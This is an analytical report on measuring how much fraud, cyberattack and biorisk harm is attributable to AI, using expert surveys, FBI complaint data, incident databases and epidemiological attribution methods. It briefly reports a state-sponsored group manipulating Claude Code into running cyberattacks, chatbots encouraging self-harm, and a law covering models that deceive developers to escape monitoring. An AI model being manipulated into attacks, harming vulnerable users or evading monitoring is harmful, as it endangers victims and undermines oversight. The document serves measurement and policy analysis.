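Estimates of biological harm depend even more on judgement, because there are no past attacks to learn from. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

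If the test result stands for a capability that causes the whole increase, the attributable fraction is

(1.5 − 0.3) / 1.5 = 80%.

The absolute increase is 1.2 percentage points. Each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the increase adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

The experts were asked what they would expect if models reached a certain score, not what the capability itself would cause. If models reached that score by early 2026, AI would have advanced quickly in general, and models might also be better at planning or at controlling laboratory equipment. The score could therefore be a good predictor of an epidemic even if the capability it measures did not cause all of the increase in risk, much as visits to a heart specialist predict heart attacks without causing them.

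The 0.3% is also an imperfect baseline, because it is the experts' overall forecast and already includes the chance that AI would reach that score. Suppose someone who gave these two answers put that chance at 10%. Their estimate of the risk without the capability would have to be about 0.17%, because 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% comes to 0.3%. The attributable fraction would then be 89%.

Most experts had thought AI would reach the score after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 already matched the top team in April 2025. If the experts had meant their answers literally, they should have raised their forecast for 2028 from 0.3% to about 1.5%. Learning that the test was easier than they had thought could also have been a reason to take it less seriously.

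Although experts had expected models to pass the exam much later than they did, they greatly overestimated how much models would help novices with practical work. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and forecasters to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they were known. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists did worst, with a median prediction of 40%.

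After hearing the results, the forecasters in a second survey lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. Parry and colleagues report that the median estimate rose to 0.7% for this fivefold uplift, a little over twice the original 0.3%. The estimate did not rise fivefold, presumably because outbreaks can also come from laboratory accidents and from people who need no help. If a third of the original risk came from people like the novices, multiplying that third by five would raise the total to 0.7%.

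A high score on a virology test raised the median forecast to 1.5% in one survey, while a demonstration of fivefold uplift raised it to only 0.7% in the other. This is odd, because a direct demonstration of uplift ought to be stronger evidence of danger than a test score. The surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the experts in the first survey probably inferred much more from the test than it measured.

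Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts from uplift instead. His model covers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause deliberately. In the scenario he models, AI greatly increases the number of science graduates able to do the laboratory work and also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that, without new safeguards, this would raise the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

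The attributable fraction is 85% for epidemics and 86% for deaths, and the attributable burden is 12,000 deaths a year. Part of the increase comes from assuming that more people would try if they thought they could succeed, and no capability test could show whether they would. The scenario also requires a much larger uplift than the Active Site trial found with mid-2025 models. Williams and colleagues' condition has already been met, but the evidence does not yet show that Righetti's has.

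Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median annual probability was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, and their median expected deaths were 2,000 and 8,000. These medians give an attributable fraction of deaths of 75%, close to Righetti's 86%, but a burden of 6,000 deaths, half his 12,000. The reviewers had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have drawn their answers towards his. For some quantities in the model, two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

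The 80% from the survey and the 85% from the model don't confirm each other much either, because Righetti co-authored the survey, checked one of his results against it, and recruited his five forecasters from its participants. Both fractions also depend heavily on a tiny baseline. If the true risk in Righetti's scenario were 1.0% but the baseline were 0.5% instead of 0.15%, which is well within his range of uncertainty, the fraction would fall from 85% to 50%.

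Taking medians creates a further problem, because the person with the median baseline need not be the person with the median later forecast. Three invented experts can reproduce the survey's figures exactly:

| | Risk now | Risk with the capability | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.05% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 25% |
| Expert C | 2% | 3% | 33% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 33% |

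Calculating the fraction of the risk due to AI from the two median risks gives 80%, although two of the three experts put it at a third or less. It would be better to calculate each expert's fraction first and then report how much the fractions vary.

Medians can also greatly understate the burden. Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are the middle results of many simulations, with 90% ranges of 146 to 35,000 and 1,200 to 305,000. The worst simulations pull the average far above the median. If the results are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the averages would be about 8,000 and 58,000 deaths. The attributable fraction would still be 86%, but the attributable burden would be about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000.

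## What do records of AI misuse say about its share of harm?

Victims report fraud and hacking every day, so these crimes leave records, unlike AI-assisted epidemics. Americans can report them to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), whose *2025 IC3 Annual Report* is the first with a section on AI. The report counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. It labels 22,364 of those complaints (2.2%) "AI related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

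Like a PAF, the 4.3% is a share of all recorded harm, but the FBI did not estimate how much of the loss AI caused.

### Where AI appears in the complaints

Investment fraud was the costliest crime in IC3's records. Business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or a supplier to get a company to wire them money, came second. AI appears much more often in investment fraud than in business email compromise.

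| Crime | AI-related complaints | Share | AI-related losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 of 72,984 | 6.0% | $632 million of $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 of 24,768 | 0.5% | $30 million of $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 of 47,794 | 1.2% | $19 million of $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 of 23,159 | 2.7% | $19 million of $929 million | 2.0% |
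| Phishing | 803 of 191,561 | 0.4% | $10 million of $216 million | 4.8% |
| Copyright and counterfeiting | 63 of 2,386 | 2.6% | $10 million of $27 million | 38% |
| Ransomware | 16 of 3,611 | 0.4% | $0 of $32 million | 0% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, so the overall 4.3% mostly reflects that one crime. The 38% for copyright and counterfeiting comes from only 63 complaints, so one or two very large claims could account for most of it.

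The shares may also be a little low, because AI is more common among the complaints that the table leaves out. The crime categories in the table add up to 76% of all complaints but only 60% of the AI-related ones.

The zero for ransomware is very weak evidence, because the FBI's ransomware losses exclude lost business, wages, files and equipment, as well as the cost of hiring outsiders to repair the damage. Some victims give no figure, and others report directly to an FBI field office, so they aren't counted. The recorded total for all ransomware is only $32 million. Anterola and colleagues assumed a baseline of $100 billion a year for ransomware against large companies, about 3,000 times as much. Their estimate presumably covers the whole world, but that can explain only a small part of the gap.

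### Why 4.3% is not a PAF

The FBI's label applies to any complaint that mentions AI. If a swindler promised huge profits from an "AI trading bot", the complaint would count even if nobody had used AI. But a victim who spent months chatting with a language model, believing it was a person, would have no reason to mention AI. The FBI thinks such omissions are common in investment fraud, where many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved.

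Correcting both errors would give the true share of losses in which criminals used AI, but this is only the first factor in Miettinen's formula. The second factor, (RR − 1) / RR, is the fraction of those losses that AI caused. Here RR is the expected loss from criminals who use AI divided by the expected loss from the same criminals without it.

The complaints allow a crude guess at RR. The average loss was about $40,000 in AI-related complaints, twice the roughly $20,000 in the others, but the ratio is much smaller when the crimes are similar. AI-related complaints are more often about investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI. Among investment frauds alone, the averages are about $145,000 and $117,000, a difference of 24%.

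Even the 24% may not be an effect of AI. Victims who lost more may write longer complaints and be more likely to mention AI, or the gangs that use AI may be better organised in other ways. But the average loss per victim does not reflect any increase in the number of victims. If AI lets a gang talk to five times as many people, expected losses could rise fivefold while the average stayed the same.

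Miettinen's formula can at least show how much depends on these unknowns. If AI raised the expected loss by a fifth, RR is 1.2 and one-sixth of AI-assisted losses are extra. If it doubled the expected loss, half are extra.

| Share of losses in which criminals used AI | PAF if AI raised the expected loss by a fifth | PAF if AI doubled it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3%, as recorded | 0.7% ($149 million) | 2.1% ($447 million) |
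| 35%, all cryptocurrency investment fraud | 5.8% ($1.2 billion) | 17% ($3.6 billion) |
| 50%, hypothetical | 8.3% ($1.7 billion) | 25% ($5.2 billion) |

The middle row is based on the assumption that criminals used AI in every cryptocurrency investment fraud, which together cost $7.28 billion in 2025, and in nothing else. The assumption is extreme, but these scams depend on long personal conversations with many victims at once, which chatbots can supply cheaply. The PAF in the table ranges from 0.7% to 25%, and the complaints do not rule out either end.

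The PAF cannot exceed the share of losses in which AI played a part, so an accurate count of AI-assisted crime would give an upper limit even if RR were unknown. The recorded 4.3% is not an upper limit, because victims often cannot tell whether AI was used.

The use of AI in a scam does not show that AI caused the loss. According to the FBI, criminal organisations based in Southeast Asia carry out much of the cryptocurrency investment fraud and force trafficked people to run the scams. If a gang replaced some of these workers with a chatbot that sent the same messages to the same victims, AI would be present in every fraud but would have caused none of the losses. If the gang instead kept all its workers and used the chatbot to reach people it would never have had time to contact, AI would have caused all the losses of those additional victims, but their complaints would look the same as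 in the first case.

Comparing losses across years does not establish AI's share either. Losses reported to IC3 rose by 145% between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that period. Between 2023 and 2025 they rose by 67%, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion. The slower percentage growth suggests that AI has not transformed fraud as a whole, although growth might have slowed even more without it.

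The phishing figures are more suggestive of AI misuse. Complaints fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 192,000 in 2025, but losses rose from $19 million to $216 million, so the average loss per complaint rose from $63 to more than $1,100. More convincing messages written by AI could explain this, but so could a change in which complaints the FBI files under phishing.

Most fraud also goes unreported. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that rate still holds, there are about 20 victims for each one who complains. Total losses are probably less than 20 times the recorded amount, because people who lose a lot have more reason to report it. If victims of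 AI-assisted fraud were as likely to complain as other victims, underreporting would leave AI's share unchanged, but the attributable burden would be much larger than any of the dollar figures in the table.

### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

In April 2025, researchers at MIT Sloan and Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based software for managing cyber risk, published the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. It examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents and linked roughly 80% of those in 2024 to attackers who used AI. The figure spread widely as a claim that AI drove four in five ransomware attacks.

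That autumn the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who tracks ransomware groups, pointed out that the paper gave no evidence for its claim that nearly every major group used AI. The paper also described the Emotet malware as AI-driven, though he said it had been defunct for years. Other security specialists agreed with him. MIT Sloan replaced the paper on its website with a notice that an update was coming in response to recent reviews.

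Beaumont's objection was that the paper had not shown that AI was present. Even if it had, linking an incident to a group that uses AI doesn't show what the group used it for. A gang that has a chatbot correct the grammar in its ransom notes would count the same as a gang whose AI agent carries out the break-in. If AI really were used in 80% of incidents but raised the expected loss by only 5%, the PAF would be about 4%. If it doubled the expected loss, the PAF would be 40%.

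In the FBI's data, 0.4% of ransomware complaints mention AI. The 80% figure is nearly 200 times that. It came from assumptions about the attackers, while the FBI's figure came from what victims wrote. A company that finds its files locked usually can't tell how the attackers wrote their code, so the true share could easily be far above 0.4% and still far below 80%.

### What company threat reports count

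AI companies can see part of what victims cannot, because some attackers use their models. Their threat reports describe accounts they caught and usually banned. Mengesha and colleagues draw on several of these reports, including data that Anthropic gave the telecommunications company Verizon for its annual study of data breaches. Between March 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic confirmed that 793 actors had broken its rules. The median actor sought help with about 15 different attack techniques, and the most extreme actors sought help with 40 to 50.

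These figures show that attackers use AI for much more than writing emails, but not how many of the attacks succeeded, what they cost, or how many the same people would have carried out anyway. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up well-known techniques. Many individual attacks would therefore plausibly have happened without AI, but greater scale could still mean many more victims.

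A company also sees only the misuse of its own models. Someone who downloads an open model and misuses it on a private computer will not appear in any company's report, and neither will someone whose misuse went undetected. A company that improves its detection will report more misuse even if the actual amount stays the same.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed the first documented large-scale cyberattack that ran with little human intervention. A state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into attacking financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies. AI carried out most of the operation, but a government can hire skilled hackers, so some of these attacks might have happened without AI, perhaps more slowly and against fewer targets.

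Calculating a PAF requires linking attackers' use of a model to the break-ins that resulted, then comparing those with break-ins by attackers who did not use AI. AI companies have information about the use, victims and their insurers have information about the damage, and no public source combines the two.

### What incident databases count

Public databases of AI incidents cover a much wider range of harms. Volunteers submit news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors review them. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the database. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news coverage, and it contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

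The databases define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions. AIID includes alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD counts only actual harm, direct or indirect, as an incident and classes potential harm as a hazard. Legal definitions are narrower. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death or serious damage to health or property. California's law on frontier AI also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

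A bigger problem is that an incident must pass through six stages to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell someone else. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within its scope. If half of the incidents reaching each stage passed it, the database would contain only 1.6% of them all. Events that are sudden, shocking and obviously connected with AI are much more likely than average to be included, especially if they happen to articulate English speakers. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain neighbourhoods in ways that are hard to notice may never appear.

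Some databases overcount as well. The OECD's monitor groups related articles within a four-day window, so an article about the same event a few weeks later can create a second incident. One entry can also represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search AIID for entries about Americans who lost money to investment scams involving deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI). The search found 21 entries for 2025, representing between 23 and 970,166 cases.

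Even a complete database of AI incidents would not be enough to calculate a PAF, because it would leave out harm in which AI played no part. For example, finding AI's share of fraud requires a count of all frauds, including those committed without AI. The FBI's data are less detailed about AI, but they include this total.

The databases also have no good way to record attacks that nearly worked. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Records of failed attempts would be particularly valuable for deliberate misuse, because without them nobody can tell whether a rise in successful attacks is due to AI making attackers more effective or to more attempts.

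### Monitoring AI incidents like a disease

Two groups of researchers have borrowed methods for studying AI incidents from epidemiology, where counts are often late, incomplete and affected by how hard people look. Both start from the fact that the number of reports can rise because people are using AI more, because each use has become more dangerous, or because the public is reporting a larger share of incidents.

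Mengesha and colleagues begin with a narrowly worded question, then estimate the harm and the exposure (the number of opportunities for that harm to occur) in each of two periods. They call the trend "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. They use two other labels, "concentrating" and "receding", when exposure is falling.

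Their main example is conversations in which Americans told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. From OpenAI's figures and surveys of web traffic, they estimated 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad conversations therefore rose by two-thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

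This counts as "mitigating" even though there were 1.6 million more bad conversations. They acknowledge that the label does not measure total harm. The 60% may be too high because OpenAI measured how often its models gave undesired answers in especially challenging conversations. The downward trend could still be right if the error was similar in both years.

If a database records 1% of incidents in each of two years, its counts are far too low, but the ratio between them is correct. Comparing the two years becomes misleading if the recorded share changes. For example, complaints that mention AI could rise next year just because more people have heard of voice cloning, even if criminals use it no more than before.

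Harm per exposure also differs from relative risk. It compares AI this year with AI last year, while a PAF requires a comparison with a world without AI. Chatbots could become safer every year and still cause most of a particular harm, or become more dangerous and still do less harm than whatever people would otherwise have used. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should subtract the harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes.

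They prefer a direct measurement from an authoritative source. If there isn't one, they combine indirect measures, and if that isn't possible, they ask experts for a range. They abstain if the experts cannot agree or if the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. Otherwise, they give each estimate a margin of uncertainty and run a simulation. In the chatbot example, "mitigating" received 59% of the weight, "escalating" 10%, and "unclassifiable" 32%.

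### Late reports and missing ones

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on reporting delays. In AIID's data on self-driving cars, the average report appeared 170 days after the incident, so counts for the most recent months are always too low. Epidemiologists correct for this by "nowcasting". If 60% of incidents are usually reported within a month, and 6 have been reported after a month, the best estimate of the eventual count is 10. This correction doesn't account for incidents that are never reported.

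They then adjust for exposure and media attention, and try to place each harm in one of six phases, from no known cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control. They could check the method on self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report every collision during testing. In the months covered by both records, AIID never had more than 4 incidents a month, while the official record had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.12. The phases calculated from each record agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% by chance.

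Some of the mismatch probably exists because the two records do not cover exactly the same cars. But if press reports are such a poor guide to collisions on public roads, they are unlikely to be a good guide to crimes that perpetrators try to hide.

Mengesha and colleagues found that crashes of automated vehicles in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but they estimated that the distance driven more than tripled, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. Abraham and colleagues also found a falling rate in the Californian data, but the decline was small enough that it could be due to chance.

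Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of "stars", a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs. Stars measure interest among programmers and might have little to do with how many fakes criminals make. The researchers also adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake". This removes some of the effect of publicity but could also remove part of the real trend, because people search for deepfakes more when deepfakes do more harm.

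After these adjustments, they found that deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months. This finding held when they varied several settings of the analysis, but the phase label was less certain. Under their six-phase rules, the period counted as "endemic and mitigated", but they called it "endemic unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to produce a lasting reduction in risk. The two labels would suggest quite different policies.

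They conclude that a statistical model cannot identify the phase by itself and that experts need to interpret the results. As an example, they used AIID's reports to pick out the main changes in California's self-driving industry, such as the arrival and withdrawal of the company Cruise. The reconstruction is sensible, but they already knew the history, so it does not show that experts could have recognised the changes at the time.

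### When the records cannot support an answer

Deliberate attacks are the hardest case for both methods. Attempted attacks are harder to count than miles driven, because attackers do not announce them and many failed attempts leave no public trace. Mengesha and colleagues studied deepfake investment scams and judged that harm and exposure were both probably rising. They could not tell which was rising faster, so they gave no classification.

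They also tried to find out whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies were becoming more harmful. In Verizon's data, breaches at financial companies known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall was probably noise, since Verizon's contributors change from year to year and the size of most companies was unknown. No source recorded which breaches involved AI. The researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated attackers now used AI in some way, and they again abstained from answering.

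Abstaining was right, because their assumption creates a problem that better reporting would not solve. If nearly every attacker uses AI, the share of cases with the exposure is close to 100%, and the PAF depends almost entirely on RR. But RR is hard to estimate when hardly any attackers work without AI, just as it was in the imaginary Lyon with no non-smokers. Researchers would have to compare today's attackers with those of earlier years, when defences and targets were also different, or run trials with volunteers, who may not behave like criminals.

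## Can harm be divided among separate capabilities?

Even an exact figure for AI's share of ransomware or fraud would cover everything criminals use the models for, from writing messages to finding flaws in software. To rank capability tests by PAF, an analyst would also have to estimate each capability's share of the harm. Epidemiologists have tried to do this for smoking, alcohol and diet, and the shares often add up to more than 100%.

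### Causes that act only together

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses Rothman's model of causes, in which a sufficient cause is a complete set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. Smoking, for example, causes lung cancer only in combination with other conditions, such as a genetic susceptibility. If any one component had been missing, that set would not have produced the disease, so the whole case is attributable to each of them.

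They illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Each year there is 1 case per 100,000 people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, they would have 3 cases instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cancers. By the same reasoning, alcohol accounts for 67%. The two shares add up to 142%, although avoiding both habits would prevent only 11 of the 12 cases, or 92%. Smoking alone adds 3 cases to the background rate of 1, and alcohol alone adds 2. The remaining 6 occur only when people do both, so they are counted in both percentages.

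The sum of the shares attributable to each cause "has no upper limit", as Rothman and Greenland put it. *The causal pie model* uses Rothman's example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. The light is 100% attributable to each of the five, so the shares add up to 500%.

Real diseases behave in much the same way. In *Graphical comparisons of relative disease burden across multiple risk factors*, the PAFs of ten risk factors for stroke range from 2.4% for diabetes to 47.9% for high blood pressure. They add up to 187%, although removing all ten risk factors would prevent roughly 90% of strokes.

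Statistical adjustment doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) describes a study of a childhood brain tumour that adjusted the PAFs of two risk factors, birthweight and the mother's consumption of processed meat, for each other. The adjusted PAFs were 56% and 52%, but the two factors together accounted for only 79%.

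This has misled people in policy arguments. In the 1970s, scientists at the American National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to workplace exposures. Some critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. The 40% may well have been too high, but this was a bad argument against it, because a worker's cancer can require both asbestos and cigarettes.

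Richard Doll and Richard Peto's 1981 table of the causes of cancer, the best-known one, made the mistake easy to make because its estimates add up to 97%. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, points out that Peto's 1985 version had nearly the same estimates but gave the total as "200 or more", because researchers would probably discover further causes that overlapped with the known ones.

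### An attack with three stages

Suppose that an attack has three stages, A, B and C, and fails unless all three succeed. The probabilities below are invented, and the chance of success at each stage does not depend on the others. (The cyber risk model from Anterola and colleagues multiplies the stages of an attack in a similar way.)

| | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C | Whole attack | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
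|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 |
| With AI | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 180 |
| With AI except at A | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 90 |
| With AI except at B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 120 |
| With AI except at C | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 150 |

AI accounts for 130 of the 180 successes, or 72%. Removing its help only at stage A would prevent 90 successes (50%), only at B 60 (33%), and only at C 30 (17%). These percentages add up to 100% by coincidence and don't divide the harm among the stages. They represent 180 prevented successes, although AI caused only 130. If AI doubled the chance of success at every stage, each percentage would be 50% and the total would be 150%.

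The surplus comes from attacks that needed AI at more than one stage. If AI never spoils a stage that would otherwise have succeeded, the 130 attacks divide as follows:

| Where the attack needed AI | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| A only | 50 |
| B only | 25 |
| C only | 10 |
| A and B | 25 |
| A and C | 10 |
| B and C | 5 |
| A, B and C | 5 |

Adding the three single-stage figures counts 40 of these attacks twice and 5 of them three times.

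The PAFs of joint causes can add up to less than 100%, although Krieger writes that they must add up to more. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the three stages by a tenth, each stage would have a PAF of 9% and the sum would be 27%. That is still more than the 25% that AI would account for overall.

In this model, the PAF for a stage is 1 minus the ratio of the chance of success without AI to the chance with it, so it doesn't depend on the other stages. But the number of successful attacks that AI help at one stage adds does depend on the others. Help at stage A adds 90 successes if attackers also have AI at B and C, but only 50 if they don't. Rothman and Greenland make the same point about disease, where the strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are.

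If nobody could complete stage A without AI, removing AI's help at that stage would prevent every attack, so the stage's PAF would be 100%. If nobody could complete stage B without AI either, its PAF would also be 100%. The two stages would then tie in the ranking, even if AI gave attackers a 90% chance of success at A and only a 5% chance at B. Such ties seem most likely for the most serious attacks, which may require several skills that a novice lacks.

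Capabilities that can replace each other cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model can help criminals enter a network either by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw. Each method works 90% of the time with AI and never without it. The criminals try both, so they get in 99% of the time. Removing either capability alone would prevent only 9% of the break-ins, but removing both would prevent all of them. A ranking by PAF could therefore put both capabilities near the bottom.

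### Making the shares add up

Sequential attribution removes the causes one at a time and gives each the cases that its removal prevents at that point. The share of cause j, after the removal of a set of causes S, is

PAF of j after S = joint PAF of S and j − joint PAF of S.

The joint PAF is the fraction of cases that would not occur if the whole set were absent. As *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* shows, the sequential shares always add up to the joint PAF of all the causes, whatever the order. In the three-stage attack, every order divides the same 130 successes:

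| Order of removal | Stage A | Stage B | Stage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 90 | 25 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 75 | 25 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Average | 69.2 | 41.7 | 19.2 |

A stage gets more credit when it is removed early, because the attacks it shares with other stages have not yet been prevented. The order can also change the ranking. Stage A ranks ahead of B in three of the six orders and ties with it in two, but B ranks ahead when the order is B, C, A.

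Mason and Tu would choose the order by asking which causes produce the others. For example, smoking in pregnancy makes low birthweight more common, so they remove smoking first and credit it with the harm it does through birthweight. They give any interaction between causes a separate share. In one of their invented examples, they attribute 8 of the 42 cases to the interaction rather than to either cause. Choosing the order this way makes sense when one cause leads to another, but AI's help at stage A does not produce its help at stage B. Attackers reach A first, but that is no reason to remove the help there first.

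Averaging over all the orders avoids having to choose one. This is the Shapley method from game theory, which divides a group's winnings among players whose contributions depend on one another. The average shares in the last row of the table are 38%, 23% and 11% of all successes, which add up to the correct 72%. In this example, the method amounts to splitting each attack equally among the stages at which it needed AI.

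*Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals* (Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues, 2016) describes averaging as the only method that meets several criteria for dividing risk rationally. The paper applies the method to chronic cough in 4,270 residents of a Norwegian county. Smoking, place of residence, and dust or gas at work jointly accounted for 60.2% of cases. The method attributed 35.0 percentage points of this to smoking, 12.7 to residence and 12.5 to dust or gas.

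Weighting all orders equally is still a convention. Ferguson and colleagues suggest giving more weight to plausible orders, such as those that begin with the risk factors easiest to change, but this would change the shares.

The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the causes. If all three stages were impossible without AI, the Shapley method would give each a third of the harm. If the analyst then split stage A into two necessary steps, there would be four causes with a quarter each, and A's total would rise from a third to a half even though the attack had not changed. A developer that wanted virology to look less important could list it as one capability and split hacking into five.

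Reporting only the joint PAF of 72% is safer, but it doesn't rank anything within the group. It also doesn't settle how broad the group should be. A broader definition of an exposure usually raises its PAF, as the lower cut-off did for blood pressure. In an extreme example from Levine, counting everyone over 15 as exposed gives age a PAF of 100% for breast cancer. Similarly, "biology" would tend to outrank "virology" because it includes more.

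Reporting the overlaps, as in the table of 130 attacks, is more informative. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes something similar for disease, in which each combination of causes gets its own weight and the weights add up to 100%. This avoids splitting the shared cases arbitrarily, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from seven for three stages to 1,023 for ten capabilities.

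More data would not settle which method to use. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* says that no statistical test can compare the approaches. Assigning each event to a single cause isn't a neutral solution either. The Global Burden of Disease project does this for health losses, and *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* argues that this makes the causes look independent when they usually are not. An incident database that filed each AI-assisted attack under one capability would have the same problem.

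### Capabilities that come bundled

The three-stage example assumes that someone could remove AI's help at one stage without affecting the others. Real capabilities are harder to separate. Coding skill can help a criminal write malware, automate a scam or analyse laboratory data, and many honest users want models to have it too.

Suppose AI's help at both stage A and stage B comes from coding skill. Removing that skill would reduce the successes from 180 to 60, so its PAF would be 67%. Removing coding could not produce the separate reductions of 50% and 33%, because it would remove the help at both stages. When test scores rise together, it is hard to estimate the effects of different capabilities. But bundling would be a problem even with perfect data, because it may be impossible to build a model that cannot code but is otherwise identical.

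Levine raises the same difficulty about obesity, because a PAF assumes that nothing else changes. Diet and exercise, liposuction and gene therapy could all make people thinner, but they would have very different effects on mortality. Removing "coding skill" is at least as vague. A developer could train a model on less code, train it to refuse requests for malware, or block suspicious users, and each measure would have a different effect on what attackers and honest programmers could do.

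Removing one cause can also change others. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* estimates that physical inactivity accounts for an average share of 19.5% of ischaemic strokes, which are caused by a blocked artery. The share falls to 16.5% if the calculation ignores how inactivity affects other risk factors, such as blood pressure. A capability that helps a model acquire or use other capabilities would raise the same issue, and nobody has a comparable causal diagram for AI.

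Levine cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne's view that dividing causation into percentages is meaningless when several forces act together. This view holds for the 45 attacks that needed AI at more than one stage, because nothing about those attacks determines how much credit each stage deserves. But we can still meaningfully ask how many attacks would fail without AI's help at stage A.

A PAF ranking is therefore well defined only once someone has specified the capabilities, what removing each one would involve, and which ones would remain. For the three-stage attack, single removals and the Shapley average both give the order A, B, C, so a ranking can sometimes be the same under different methods. Bundling and interchangeable capabilities make that much less likely in practice.

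### The effect of a named safeguard

The effect of one safeguard on one kind of attack is easier to define, because it doesn't require dividing anything. Ferguson and O'Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, calculate something similar for one pathway to stroke. They estimate that strokes would fall by 3.1% if physical inactivity no longer had a harmful effect on people's waist-to-hip ratio.

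Suppose a filter lowers the chance of success at stage A from 0.4 to 0.3, and account monitoring lowers the chance at stage B from 0.75 to 0.6. Used alone, the filter would prevent 25% of successful attacks and the monitoring 20%. Together they would prevent 40%, not 45%, because either measure alone would stop some of the same attacks.

If the developer already uses the filter, adding the monitoring would prevent 27 attacks per 1,000 attempts instead of 36. This calculation is sequential, but the order is not arbitrary because the filter is already in place. Ferguson and O'Connell likewise suggest sequential fractions for deciding which risk factor to target after a successful campaign against smoking. The 27 applies only to attacks that go through these three stages, so the developer would need a separate estimate for every other kind of attack that the monitoring might stop.

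## Would removing a capability remove the harm attributed to it?

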